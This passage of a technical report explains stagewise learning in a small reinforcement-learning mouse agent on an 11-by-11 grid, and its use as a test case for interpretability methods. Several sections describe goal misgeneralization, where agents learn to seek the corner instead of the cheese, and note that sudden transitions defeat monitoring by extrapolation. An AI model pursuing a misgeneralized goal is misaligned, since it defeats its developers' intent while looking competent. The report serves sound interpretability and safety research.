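# Stagewise learning in small reinforcement learning agents, and its use for testing interpretability methods

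## Small agents that learn in stages, and why they are studied

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and changes so that the actions that led to high scores become more likely. When the program is a neural network, its score often rises gradually during training, but some small networks keep to one simple behaviour for a long time, then switch quickly to a better one and keep to that. Researchers call this stagewise learning. They study it partly for its own sake and partly because a network that changes in known steps is convenient for testing interpretability methods, which are tools for working out what happens inside a network.

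The main example is a mouse in an open grid of 11 by 11 cells with one piece of cheese. In many training episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner; in the others it can be anywhere. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer this mouse and tracked its behaviour during training. In phase 1, early in training, the mouse moves up half of the time and left half of the time, wherever the cheese is. In phase 2, it takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if there is one. In phase 3, late in training, it goes straight to the cheese. Each phase is a stage, a stretch of training in which behaviour stays roughly constant, and a short transition separates each from the next.

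### The vocabulary, with the mouse as example

The agent is what acts, here the network that steers the mouse. A state is a complete description of the situation, which in this task consists of the mouse's cell and the cheese's cell, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action (up, down, left, right) in each state. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the policy. An episode is one attempt, from a start state until the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out.

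Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. Discounting makes a direct route to the cheese worth more than a long one, which would otherwise give the same reward. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so cheese reached on move T is worth γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.98, the value in the run above, cheese in the next cell is worth 1, and cheese in the diagonally opposite corner, 20 moves away, is worth at most 0.98^19, or about 0.68. This discounted total is the return of the episode. The expected return R averages it over the start states and the policy's random choices.

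Regret is what remains to be gained: G = R_max − R, the expected return of the best possible policy minus that of the current one. Two start states show how it works. In one, the cheese is in the top-left corner and the mouse is on the top row, three cells to the right of it. In the other, the cheese is three cells to the right of the mouse. Both need three moves, so the best possible return is 0.98², or 0.96. Simple arithmetic gives what the mouse can expect in each phase:

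| Start state | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, mouse three cells to its right | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Cheese three cells to the right of the mouse | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

In phase 1, the mouse loses a little reward in the first case, because half of its moves bump into the top wall, and all of it in the second, because it never moves right. Phase 2 removes the loss in the first case only, and phase 3 removes it in both. A policy's regret is the average of these losses over all start states, weighted by how often each one occurs, so each transition appears on a graph as a sudden drop in regret.

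The agent learns by REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. The network plays a batch of episodes, sampling its actions from its current policy. For each action taken, the algorithm shifts the weights to make that action more probable in that state, by an amount proportional to the discounted reward that followed. The training has no labels for correct moves, so the update strengthens whatever moves preceded the cheese. An episode that ends without cheese contributes nothing to the update, so a mouse that only walks up and left learns nothing from episodes where that route misses the cheese.

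### An agent that stops halfway

After 2,000 updates (checkpoint 2,000), the agent was in phase 2. If training had stopped there, the agent would have looked fully trained on levels with the cheese in the corner. But if the cheese were near the right-hand wall, the mouse would have walked just as directly to the empty corner from most cells.

That looks very much like goal misgeneralization, the subject of a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when, in situations unlike its training, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The mouse's environment simplifies one from that line of work. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a version where the cheese is always in the corner during training. They found that the agent learns to seek the corner and keeps doing so when the cheese is elsewhere.

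Elliott and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization is "arguably" an example of what their theory describes, and the hedge is warranted. When the cheese is always in the corner during training, the data fit both seeking the cheese and seeking the corner, so a corner-seeking agent has no regret left to remove. The mouse partway through training, by contrast, has seen many levels with the cheese elsewhere and has been failing them. On a strict reading, its learning is incomplete rather than wrongly generalized.

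Elliott and colleagues argue that a policy from early in training can be a different kind of solution from the later one. Such a policy persists because it is simpler, and is replaced only after enough experience. They contrast this with what they describe as the common view, that an early policy is a rough version of the later one and more training refines it. Langosco and colleagues' main suggestion for the cause of goal misgeneralization was also a bias towards simplicity. If this is right, a developer who sees an agent in a long stage of steady, competent behaviour has no good reason to assume that more of the same training would only refine that behaviour, or that it already reflects the intended goal.

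### Reading a network while it forms

Most interpretability research analyses networks after training. Developmental interpretability, a research programme begun in 2023 and based at the research organisation Timaeus, studies how structure forms during training. A trained network contains all of its mechanisms at once, and they overlap. If one of them formed in a short transition, a researcher can compare the network just before and just after, which leaves much less to explain. The programme is deliberately compared to embryology, because an organ is easier to understand for someone who has watched it grow.

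Another argument for studying stagewise learning concerns safety. While a network changes slowly, an observer can extrapolate from its recent behaviour to see where it is heading. This fails when the network changes suddenly, so sudden transitions are especially important to monitor.

The programme rests on a bet that networks acquire enough of their knowledge in transitions to make transitions a useful unit of study, though its proponents never claimed that all of it is acquired this way. Comparing a network before and after a transition has much less of an advantage where structure builds up gradually, and it is not yet known how much of a large network's knowledge develops gradually.

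The first evidence came from supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce given answers, such as the next word of a text. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found transitions in small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it). In 2024, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used the geometry of the loss, the supervised counterpart of regret, to divide the training of a transformer language model into discrete stages. Their paper, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, also linked these stages to changes in the model's behavior and internal structure. Small language models of this kind first learn which word fragments tend to follow which, then learn longer sequences, and then develop a mechanism that continues patterns from earlier in the text.

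Many of those stages barely show in the loss curve, which slopes down without clear plateaus. The method's ability to find them is a strength, but a boundary that only the method detects is hard to check. The mouse's stages, by contrast, are plain to anyone who watches it move, so a researcher can test whether a geometric measurement finds boundaries that are certainly there.

Since then the work has moved to finer measurements and larger networks. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a chosen component of a small language model responds when the training text shifts slightly, for instance towards code or legal documents. Murfet and colleagues have since applied the technique, which uses quantities called susceptibilities, to a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is still small next to commercial systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu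 and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, lists developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations. Others include seeking complete mechanistic understanding and trying to have models interpret themselves.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* that most interpretability work has dealt with supervised learning, although companies now deploy reinforcement learning agents on a large scale. They extend susceptibilities to the mouse agent.

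### Earlier sightings

Researchers had reported stages in reinforcement learning before 2026. In their first paper, Elliott and colleagues cite two earlier reports, one about chess and one in a 2020 paper by Clift and colleagues on logic and a variant of the transformer.

The chess study concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether its network nevertheless contains the concepts that human players use. They chose a broad set of concepts, from the existence of a passed pawn (a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop) to an overall evaluation of the position. For each concept they fitted a probe, a simple linear formula for predicting the concept's value from the activity in one part of the network.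 They repeated this throughout the network and at many points in training, which let them chart what the network represents, where, and when in training it appears.

Many concepts could be predicted better from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network than from the raw board, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them. Many also emerged at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves changed quickly and drastically. At first it judged positions mostly by material, the count of pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late. A second training run developed very similarly.

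How far this supports learning in stages is debatable, because one burst of change followed by slower refinement is a looser pattern than a series of plateaus. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that probes can show a concept correlates with the network's activity, but not whether the network uses it. In the 2022 journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, they claim to reconstruct the concepts "at least in part". A later paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reports extracting concepts from the network that were new to human experts and teaching them to four top grandmasters. This is better evidence that the network holds real chess knowledge, but it concerns the trained program and does not address the order of learning.

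### What a test case has to offer

AlphaZero is worth exploring with interpretability methods, but it is poorly suited to testing them. Nobody knows how the network chooses a move, so nobody can check whether a method's explanation is correct. To test a method, researchers need a case where they already know some of the answers.

The first requirement is therefore behaviour that the researcher understands completely, which makes it possible to answer questions about the network with a certainty that is rare for large language models. In phase 1, for example, the mouse ignores the cheese, so the layers that process the picture of the grid can contribute little to its behaviour. A method that ranked them as the most important part of the network in that phase would be clearly wrong.

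Regret should also be exactly computable. With only 14,520 states, a computer can calculate the expected return of any policy, including the best one, without estimating it from samples. If a measurement fluctuates, the researcher then knows that the cause is not an error in estimating the agent's performance.

Repeating training runs matters because networks that start from different random weights can learn the same behaviour but compute it differently. Training the mouse takes so little compute that several of the experiments by Elliott and colleagues use around a hundred runs. In one experiment, with the cheese placed uniformly at random, most of the networks treated one or two directions differently from the rest, but the directions varied from run to run. A researcher with only one run might have wrongly concluded that such networks generally treat a particular direction, such as left,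 differently.

The last requirement is that something should change inside the network while its behaviour stays the same. Otherwise a method could pass every test just by redescribing the behaviour, and there would be no reason to look inside the network. The mouse meets this requirement in phase 3, where the policy barely changes for thousands of updates while the local learning coefficient, a measure of the network's complexity, gradually falls.

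This requirement is in tension with the first one. The method adds little when the agent's behaviour already reveals the answer, but when it doesn't, the researcher has to check the method against other measurements that could have given a different result.

Another common way to get a network with known contents is to briefly train a language model further on narrow data, then test whether a method can find what the training added. This gives researchers a definite answer to look for, but it may leave unusually conspicuous traces, so a method could succeed on that model and fail on a network that acquired the same trait through ordinary training. The experimenters chose where to put the cheese, but the mouse reached phase 2 through ordinary training.

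## Choosing the environment and training the agent

The mouse moves within an 11 by 11 area surrounded by a wall one cell thick, so the full grid is 13 by 13. If the mouse tries to move into the wall, it stays where it is. The cheese does not move during an episode. The network receives the entire grid at every step, so it needs no memory of earlier steps. Only the start state and the mouse's choice of action are random.

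In such a bare environment, the exact regret takes little work to compute. For one position of the cheese, let V(s) be the expected return when the mouse starts in cell s, and let s′ be the cell where action a takes it. Then

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) × (1 if s′ is the cheese's cell, otherwise γ V(s′)).

The mouse can start in 120 cells, which gives 120 linear equations with 120 unknowns. A computer solves these almost instantly. Repeating this for all 121 positions of the cheese covers all 14,520 states, and averaging V over the start states gives the expected return R. If episodes have a length limit, the computer instead starts from V = 0 and applies the equation once for each step allowed. On a grid without inner walls, the length d of the shortest route is the number of rows plus the number of columns separating the mouse from the cheese, so the best possible return is γ^(d−1).

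Deterministic moves also matter for the theory that Elliott and colleagues use to explain the stages. Their main theorem assumes that no single episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same start state. This holds when moves are deterministic, because a sequence of moves that works once works every time. On a slippery floor, a lucky mouse could earn more than the best policy's average, which would make the regret of that episode negative. Environments with this kind of luck mostly fall outside the theorem.

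### The maze behind the open grid

The original environment was a randomly generated maze. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how often an agent must encounter cheese outside the corner before it learns to seek the cheese instead of the corner. They varied the share of training levels with the cheese away from the corner from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also trained some agents on none of these levels and others on only these levels. They tested every agent with the cheese away from the corner.

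Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, produced agents that sought the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. These agents had learned to reach the corner, since they scored well when the cheese was there and still went there when it wasn't.

A theorem in the same paper shows why this can happen. A policy that ignores the cheese loses return only on levels where the two goals conflict. If those levels are rare enough, the average loss is smaller than the shortfall left by imperfect training, so the policy counts as nearly optimal. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and the evidence that training finds them comes from the experiments.

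Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that pick training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. A second program stores levels where this gap is large, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that ignores the cheese therefore gets more and more mazes where the cheese is away from its usual place. All of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents when such mazes made up only 1% of the underlying distribution, and some did so with fewer. The weaker methods failed when such mazes were so rare that the program seldom found any to store.

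Their results also show that estimating regret poorly can make a method worse than ordinary training. This happened in another of their environments, where the mouse collects keys and opens chests. One method estimated the best possible return on a level as the highest return achieved on it so far, and it did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers instead computed the best possible return with a graph algorithm, the same method worked at every nonzero share they tested, although they still had to estimate the current policy's return from samples.

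Elliott and colleagues removed the inner walls and kept the mouse, the corner and most of the network. They also replaced the training algorithm, so the 10% threshold may not apply to their agent.

### The mixing parameter and the discount factor

Two settings largely decide which stages appear. The mixing parameter α controls where the cheese starts:

Λ_α = (1 − α) Λ_corner + α Λ_uniform.

Λ_corner puts the cheese in the top-left corner and the mouse in a random other cell. Λ_uniform puts both in random cells. Before each episode, the program picks Λ_uniform with probability α and Λ_corner otherwise.

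The interesting cases are those with α between 0 and 1. When α = 0, an agent that seeks the corner has no regret. When α = 1, the corner has no special value, and the agent learns to go to the cheese without first passing through a corner-seeking stage.

Counting the start states shows that a phase 2 mouse gets the best possible return on every corner level and on the 29% of uniform start states where the cheese lies on a shortest route to the corner. It gets no reward on the other 71%, so its regret is proportional to α, at about 0.62α with γ = 0.98. At α = 0.6 the regret is 0.37, out of a best possible return of about 0.86. At α = 0.01 it would be 0.006, so the mouse would gain very little by learning to seek the cheese. The exact numbers are different in mazes, but the same reasoning helps to explain why Abdel Sadek and colleagues found agents still seeking the corner when training ended.

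The discount factor γ determines how much a detour reduces the return. When the cheese is in the corner and a phase 1 mouse starts three cells to its right, the moves wasted on the top wall reduce the return by 0.03 at γ = 0.99, 0.06 at γ = 0.98 and 0.08 at γ = 0.97. A lower γ thus gives the agent a stronger incentive to move from phase 1 to phase 2. With γ = 1 and enough time, wasted moves would not reduce the return, and phase 2 would have no advantage over phase 1 on corner levels.

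Elliott and colleagues trained agents with these three values of γ and with α at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, using 14 or 15 random seeds for each combination. At γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped phase 2. The researchers chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 for the main case because this combination most often gave both transitions. That is a sensible way to build a test case, but it makes the regular appearance of three phases weak evidence of how common stages are in reinforcement learning generally.

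For their work on susceptibilities, Elliott and colleagues added two more settings. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, some runs pass through phase 2 and others skip it, so the two groups can be compared. With α = 1 and γ = 0.98, the training data do not favour any direction, so any difference in how a network treats left and right must have another source.

### The network

The agent uses a version of IMPALA, a 2018 network design for reinforcement learning from images. A table with a separate entry for each of the 14,520 states could represent the best policy, but it would have no layers to examine, and learning about one state would not help with any other.

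The network's input consists of three 13 by 13 layers of zeros and ones, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Three convolutional blocks process this input. A convolution applies the same small filter, here 3 by 3 cells, at every position, so the network can recognise a pattern in one part of the grid after learning it in another. Each block begins with a convolution, then shrinks the grid by taking the largest value in each small neighbourhood. It then applies two pairs of convolutions, adding each pair's input to its output. The last block outputs a 2 by 2 grid with 32 numbers at each position.

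Two feedforward layers, in which every input connects to every output, turn these 128 numbers into a summary of 256. The policy layer then produces four scores, which a standard formula (softmax) converts into the probabilities of the four moves. Elliott and colleagues list the number of weights in each part:

| Part | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | 7 × 7 × 16 | 9,728 |
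| Convolutional block 2 | 4 × 4 × 32 | 41,632 |
| Convolutional block 3 | 2 × 2 × 32 | 46,240 |
| Feedforward layer 1 | 256 | 33,024 |
| Feedforward layer 2 | 256 | 65,792 |
| Policy layer | 4 | 1,028 |
| Total | | 197,444 |

Elliott and colleagues replaced the original IMPALA's memory component, an LSTM, with a second feedforward layer. They also removed the output that estimates future reward, because their training algorithm doesn't use it.

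The network is far larger than the task requires, with more than 13 weights for every possible state. Many different weight settings therefore produce the same behaviour, which allows the internal changes that a test case needs.

### The update rule

REINFORCE changes the weights w in the direction

(1/B) Σ_i Σ_t r(τ_i, ≥t) × ∇_w log π_w(a_i,t | s_i,t).

Here B is the number of trajectories in the batch. A trajectory τ_i records the state s_i,t and action a_i,t at each step t of one attempt. The two sums run over all trajectories and all their steps.

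The term r(τ_i, ≥t) is the reward-to-go, the reward that came after action t, discounted from that moment on. If the mouse reaches the cheese on its third move and γ is 0.98, the rewards-to-go for the three moves are 0.96, 0.98 and 1.

The last term, ∇_w log π_w(a_i,t | s_i,t), is a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the log probability of the chosen action rises as that weight increases. Changing the weights in this direction makes the action more likely in that state. The logarithm keeps common actions from being reinforced more just because the policy picks them more often. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so an action that the policy rarely picks gets a larger push when it occurs.

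The rule comes from differentiating the expected return. If q_w(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ for an agent with weights w, the expected return is the sum of q_w(τ) r(τ) over all trajectories. Its gradient is the sum of r(τ) ∇q_w(τ), which equals the sum of q_w(τ) r(τ) ∇log q_w(τ). This is an average over trajectories, so the agent can estimate it by playing. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities along a trajectory into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum have zero gradient because they don't depend on the weights, so the agent can improve without a model of how the grid works.

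The rule differs slightly from the exact gradient of R. The return discounts from the start of the episode, so the exact gradient would give each of the three moves above the same factor, 0.96. The rule instead restarts the discount at every move, as is common practice, which gives late moves somewhat more influence. Both versions have the same best policies.

Many policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from the reward-to-go, usually an estimate of the agent's expected return from that state. Only actions that turn out better than expected then become more likely. Elliott and colleagues use no baseline, so their update reinforces every action before a success. If the mouse stands next to the cheese, bumps into a wall and then steps onto the cheese, the update weights the bump by 0.98 and the step by 1. The agent learns to prefer the step only because these slightly larger weights add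 up over many episodes. Learning this way is noisy, but large batches average out much of the noise. The plain rule also stays close to the theory, which describes learning in terms of regret alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had used PPO, a more elaborate method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

### Training settings, and three numbers that do not fit

The Adam optimiser uses each gradient to update the weights, scaling each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. The learning rate stays at 0.00005 throughout, so an update typically changes a weight by no more than about that amount. Many copies of the environment run in parallel, and each contributes a 64-step rollout to every update.

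A run of 5 billion environment steps took Elliott and colleagues about three hours on one RTX-4090 graphics card. In the susceptibilities paper, they doubled the length to 10 billion steps, which took about four hours on the newer RTX-5090. They estimate that training all the models for that paper took around 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of about 750 of these longer runs.

Anyone who rebuilds the agent from the two papers will run into three inconsistencies, one of which concerns α. Elliott and colleagues say in the caption to their main figure that the cheese is in the corner in about a third of episodes, but in the text they give α = 0.6 for the same run. That value would put the cheese in the corner in 40% of episodes, plus another half a percent from uniform placements that happen to land there. A third would require α of about 0.67, which they did not test. The susceptibilities paper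 also gives 0.6 for these models, so 0.6 is almost certainly right.

The time limit is less clear, because Elliott and colleagues describe episodes that end after 128 steps but rollouts of 64, and use the same symbol for both. This makes little difference once the agent has reached phase 1. Even from the opposite corner, a phase 1 mouse needs about 24 moves on average to reach the top-left corner, and a phase 3 mouse never needs more than 20. A phase 1 or phase 2 mouse that has missed the cheese will never reach it, however long the episode lasts. The limit matters mainly at the start of training, when the mouse wanders at random and sometimes finds the cheese late, for a return of 0.27 or less.

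The number of updates is a bigger problem. The susceptibilities paper by Elliott and colleagues lists 2,400 parallel environments, which at 64 steps each makes 153,600 steps per update. At that rate, 10 billion steps would take about 65,000 updates, but the last checkpoint, numbered by update, is 16,270. The stagewise learning paper lists 9,600 environments, or 614,400 steps per update, which would give 16,276 updates, close to the last checkpoint. Elsewhere, the susceptibilities paper also gives a batch size of roughly 600,000 steps.

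The training times also suggest 9,600 environments rather than 2,400. If each update used only 153,600 steps, the newer card would have processed about 174,000 steps per second, compared with 450,000 on the older one. The 2,400 is probably a mistake, or perhaps the size of one of four portions that make up a batch. For a replication, 9,600 environments is the safer choice.

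## Finding the stages in a training run

Checkpoints are copies of the network's weights saved at different points in a training run. Elliott and colleagues space them logarithmically, so the number of updates grows by a roughly constant percentage from one checkpoint to the next. This spacing suits a run in which early changes take few updates and later ones take thousands. The first step in finding stages is to plot the exact regret at every checkpoint against the number of updates on a logarithmic scale. Flat stretches of the curve are candidate stages, and steep drops are candidate transitions.

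The curve measures only the mouse's performance, so the next step is to see how it behaves by drawing its policy at one checkpoint from each flat stretch. The drawing keeps the cheese in a fixed position and has an arrow in every cell, with horizontal part π(right) − π(left) and vertical part π(up) − π(down). Elliott and colleagues took this method from a 2023 paper by Mini and colleagues on a maze-solving network. In phase 1, every arrow points diagonally up and left. In phase 2, the arrows on the top row point left and those in the left column point up. In phase 3, the arrows lead to the cheese from everywhere.

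These drawings can mislead. Opposite moves cancel, so a mouse that goes left half the time and right the other half has no arrow, just like a mouse that picks all four moves at random. When the cheese is in the corner, phases 2 and 3 look the same, so telling them apart requires drawings for several cheese positions.

A researcher can use a drawing to describe the agent's behavior in words, such as "goes to the corner". To check that description at every checkpoint of every run, the researcher has to turn it into a condition on the move probabilities.

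### The phases as regions of policy space

A policy for this grid is a list of four probabilities for each of the 14,520 states, or 58,080 numbers. It is therefore a point in a space with 58,080 dimensions, and a behaviour is a region of that space. Elliott and colleagues define five regions, mostly by listing moves that must have probability zero:

| Phase | Behaviour | Condition |
|---|---|---|
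| 1 | Up or left at random | Up and left each have probability 1/2 in every state |
| 2a | Shortest route to the corner | Never right or down; never up on the top row; never left in the left column |
| 2b | Shortest route to the corner, through the cheese where possible | As 2a, and never left when directly below the cheese, never up when directly to its right |
| 2c | Straight to the cheese, but only from one side | Never right; from the cheese's column or further right, never down unless the cheese is lower and never up unless it is higher |
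| 3 | Straight to the cheese | Never move up, down, left or right unless the cheese lies further in that direction |

This report refers to phase 2b simply as phase 2. Phase 2c, which appears only in some runs, also has a mirror version with rows in place of columns. Before phase 1, the untrained mouse moves at random in all four directions.

The conditions for phase 2b allow any mixture of up and left when the mouse is away from the walls and outside the cheese's row and column, so a phase 1 mouse already meets them in three quarters of all states. It breaks them only in the top row, in the left column, below the cheese in the same column, and to the right of the cheese in the same row, a total of 3,620 states.

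If the mouse is in the top-left corner and the cheese is elsewhere, the conditions for phases 2a and 2b forbid all four moves, so no policy can satisfy them in those 120 states. The published conditions for phase 2c omit one that the description requires, "never left in the cheese's column". Without it, the mouse can move left out of that column, and it then can't reach the cheese because it never moves right.

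### Measuring the distance to a phase

No checkpoint satisfies the conditions exactly, because softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero. Elliott and colleagues therefore count a checkpoint as being in phase P when

min over π in P of ‖π_w − π‖ < 0.15 × d_P.

The left side is the straight-line distance from the current policy to the nearest point of the region, and d_P is the largest possible distance from the region. For every phase except phase 1, the paper's formula for d_P is equivalent to the square root of the number of forbidden probabilities. If the nearest point need not be a valid policy, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared forbidden probabilities, so in those phases the ratio of this distance to d_P is their root mean square. This version also gives a sensible value for the 120 states where every move is forbidden.

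The rule is fairly lenient. A checkpoint counts as phase 3 if every forbidden move has a probability just under 0.15. It also counts if the mouse behaves perfectly in a little over 95% of states and always makes a forbidden move in the rest.

The distance counts all states equally, however often they occur in training. The 120 states with the cheese in the corner are 0.8% of the total, so a mouse could go wrong in every one of them and still be classified as phase 3. But at α = 0.6 about 40% of its episodes start in those states, so the failure would show in its regret. A researcher should therefore keep both the regret curve and the distance, and use each to check the other.

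The threshold also has to be smaller than the distance between neighbouring phases. Phase 1 breaks the conditions for phase 2b in 3,620 states, which gives a ratio of 0.169 between the two phases. This agrees well with Elliott and colleagues' observation that the rule starts to report phase 2b too early when the threshold is above 0.16. The same calculation puts phase 1 only 0.144 from phase 2a, so a perfect phase 1 mouse would also pass as phase 2a. In the susceptibilities paper, Elliott and colleagues describe the threshold as a share of the diameter of policy space. With that definition, phase 1 is 0.151 from phase 2a, still too close to separate them.

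Elliott and colleagues tested how much the choice of 0.15 matters by varying the threshold for runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 that showed all three main phases. Between 0.08 and 0.16, the median time from phase 2b to phase 3 stayed within 25% of its value at 0.15. The time from phase 1 to phase 2b was more sensitive, staying within 10% only for thresholds from 0.12 to 0.16, and was 43% longer at 0.085. Below 0.05, the rule detected no phases in any run.

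The threshold has little effect on which phases appear in a typical run, but it does affect their measured timing, such as "phase 2 begins at update 990". Timings from different runs are comparable only if the researcher uses the same threshold for all of them.

### How many start states each phase solves

A phase 2 mouse reaches the cheese when the cheese is in its row or higher, and in its column or further left. Counting these start states gives the 29% mentioned earlier. With 11 rows, there are 11 × 12 / 2 = 66 ways to choose rows for the mouse and cheese so that the cheese is level with the mouse or above it. There are also 66 ways to choose their columns. Of the 66 × 66 = 4,356 combinations, 121 put the mouse and cheese in the same cell, which leaves 4,235 of the 14,520 start states.

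At α = 0.6, 40% of episodes come from the corner distribution, and the mouse solves all of those. It also solves 29% of the remaining 60%, so it reaches the cheese in 57.5% of episodes.

A mouse that ignores the cheese on its way to the corner finds it only by luck. If it starts r rows below the corner and c columns to the right, it enters r + c new cells on the way, whichever shortest route it takes. The average of r + c over the grid is 10, and the cheese can be in any of 120 cells, so the mouse finds it from 8.3% of uniform starts. This holds for phase 1 too, since bumping into a wall costs time but doesn't change how many cells the mouse enters. The same kind of counting gives the other shares:

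| Phase | Uniform starts solved | Episodes solved at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, or 2a ignoring the cheese | 8.3% | 45% |
| 2b | 29.2% | 57.5% |
| 2c | 54.2% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

For phase 1, "solved" means only that the mouse gets there, often by a slower route than necessary.

A phase 2 mouse always finds the cheese from some start states and never from others, so a success rate of 57.5% is the share of episodes that begin in the first group. That share depends heavily on the mixture of training levels. The same behaviour would succeed in 72% of episodes at α = 0.4 and 50% at α = 0.7, so success rate is a poor way to recognise a phase in runs with different settings.

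### Which settings show phase 2, and when it begins

Elliott and colleagues applied the distance rule to all twelve of their combinations of α and γ. Runs reached phase 1 very early under every combination. All runs skipped phase 2 under two of the combinations, and some runs skipped it under a third, γ = 0.98 with α = 0.7.

For the runs that did enter phase 2, the researchers fitted a formula to the number of updates before the transition from phase 1:

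−180.2 + 687.9 α + 15.1 / (1 − γ).

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which future reward still matters. It is 33 at γ = 0.97, 50 at 0.98 and 100 at 0.99. The formula gives these values, rounded to the nearest ten:

| | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4 | 600 | 850 | 1,600 |
| α = 0.5 | 670 | 920 | 1,670 |
| α = 0.6 | 740 | 990 | Phase 2 skipped |
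| α = 0.7 | 800 | 1,060 (some runs skip) | Phase 2 skipped |

The formula fits very closely, with R² = 0.993 and a worst error of 9.1%. Most of the fit comes from γ, which shifts the prediction by about 1,000 updates across the grid, compared with about 200 for α. The formula was fitted to only three values of γ, so it describes this grid and is not a general law of learning. For example, at α = 0 and γ = 0.9, it would predict a transition 29 updates before training began.

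In the fit, the transition comes later as α grows, by about 69 updates for every increase of 0.1. This is puzzling, because Elliott and colleagues argue that a larger α strengthens the incentive to leave phase 1 by placing the cheese away from the corner more often, which should bring the transition forward. A smaller γ also strengthens this incentive, and in the fit the transition does come earlier when γ is smaller.

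Both can be true if a larger gain does not mean faster learning. A phase 2 mouse's success rate on uniform starts is 21 percentage points higher than a phase 1 mouse's, so the gain from the transition grows with α. But REINFORCE learns only from episodes that reach the cheese. By the counts above, a phase 1 mouse reaches it in 63% of episodes at α = 0.4 but only 36% at α = 0.7. Having fewer successful episodes per update could easily outweigh the larger gain. A researcher could test this conjecture by enlarging the batches at high α until each contains as many successful episodes as at low α.

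Fourteen or fifteen seeds per setting are also too few to show that agents never skip a phase at that setting. In the susceptibilities paper, Elliott and colleagues trained 104 agents at α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a setting where they had not previously reported skipping. Of these, 79 visited phase 2 and 25 went directly to phase 3.

A phase can also be missing because training ended too soon. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, only 35% of 105 runs had reached phase 3 by update 5,000, but 91% had by update 16,270. Someone who stopped at 5,000 would have concluded that most of these agents never learn to seek the cheese.

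### Are the stages really there?

Saying that training has stages means only that behaviour changes much faster in some stretches of training than in others. Nothing in this training is discrete, since each update changes the weights only slightly, the dates of the stages depend on a threshold, and no checkpoint matches its phase exactly.

The logarithmic axis is a more serious problem, because it can create the appearance of stages. Suppose regret decayed as e^(−t/1000), where t is the number of updates. It would fall by 10% of its initial value in the first 100 updates, by another 85% by update 3,000, and by very little after that. On a logarithmic axis, this smooth decay looks like a plateau, a sudden drop and a second plateau. The sum of a fast decay and a slow one looks like a staircase with two steps on this axis.

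On a linear axis, any sum of such decays is steepest at the start and flattens from then on, whereas a real plateau is followed by a faster fall. Anyone who finds stages on a logarithmic plot should therefore redraw the curve on a linear axis and check that the fall speeds up again after the plateau.

Phase 2 should pass this check easily. It typically begins near update 990, and most runs had not reached phase 3 by update 5,000, so it appears on a linear axis as a wide plateau with a drop at its end. Phase 1 fills much of the logarithmic plot but looks much shorter on a linear axis, because it takes up only about 6% of a run of 16,270 updates.

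The transition into phase 2 is also more gradual than it looks. The 43% delay at the stricter threshold suggests that the mouse keeps moving towards the ideal phase 2 policy for a few hundred updates after it is first counted as being in phase 2, though some of the delay may come from a change in which runs qualified. This is a short time compared with the thousands of updates it then spends in phase 2, but not compared with the length of phase 1.

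Averaging over runs has the opposite effect and hides stages. Different runs reach phase 3 thousands of updates apart, so their average regret declines gradually even if regret drops suddenly in every run. Finding the stages therefore requires looking at runs one at a time.

Whether stages are visible also depends on what the researcher measures. In the runs by Elliott and colleagues, the overall size of the weights rises steadily from about 70 to 77. Phases 2 and 3 are both optimal on corner levels, so regret on those levels alone cannot separate them, although the LLC estimated there often still jumps. The stages are thus stages of behaviour over a particular set of start states, and other quantities can change smoothly through them.

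Regret might also exaggerate how suddenly behaviour changes. Reaching distant cheese takes many good moves, so a small improvement in each move can produce a large improvement in the result. The policy distance guards against this because it compares the probabilities of single moves. Researchers should plot the distance itself, since applying a threshold makes even a smooth change look sudden.

### Other ways of finding stages

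The distance rule finds only behaviours that somebody has already described. If a run spends a thousand updates doing something else, the rule leaves an unexplained gap between phases. Phase 2c would have looked like such a gap before anyone defined it.

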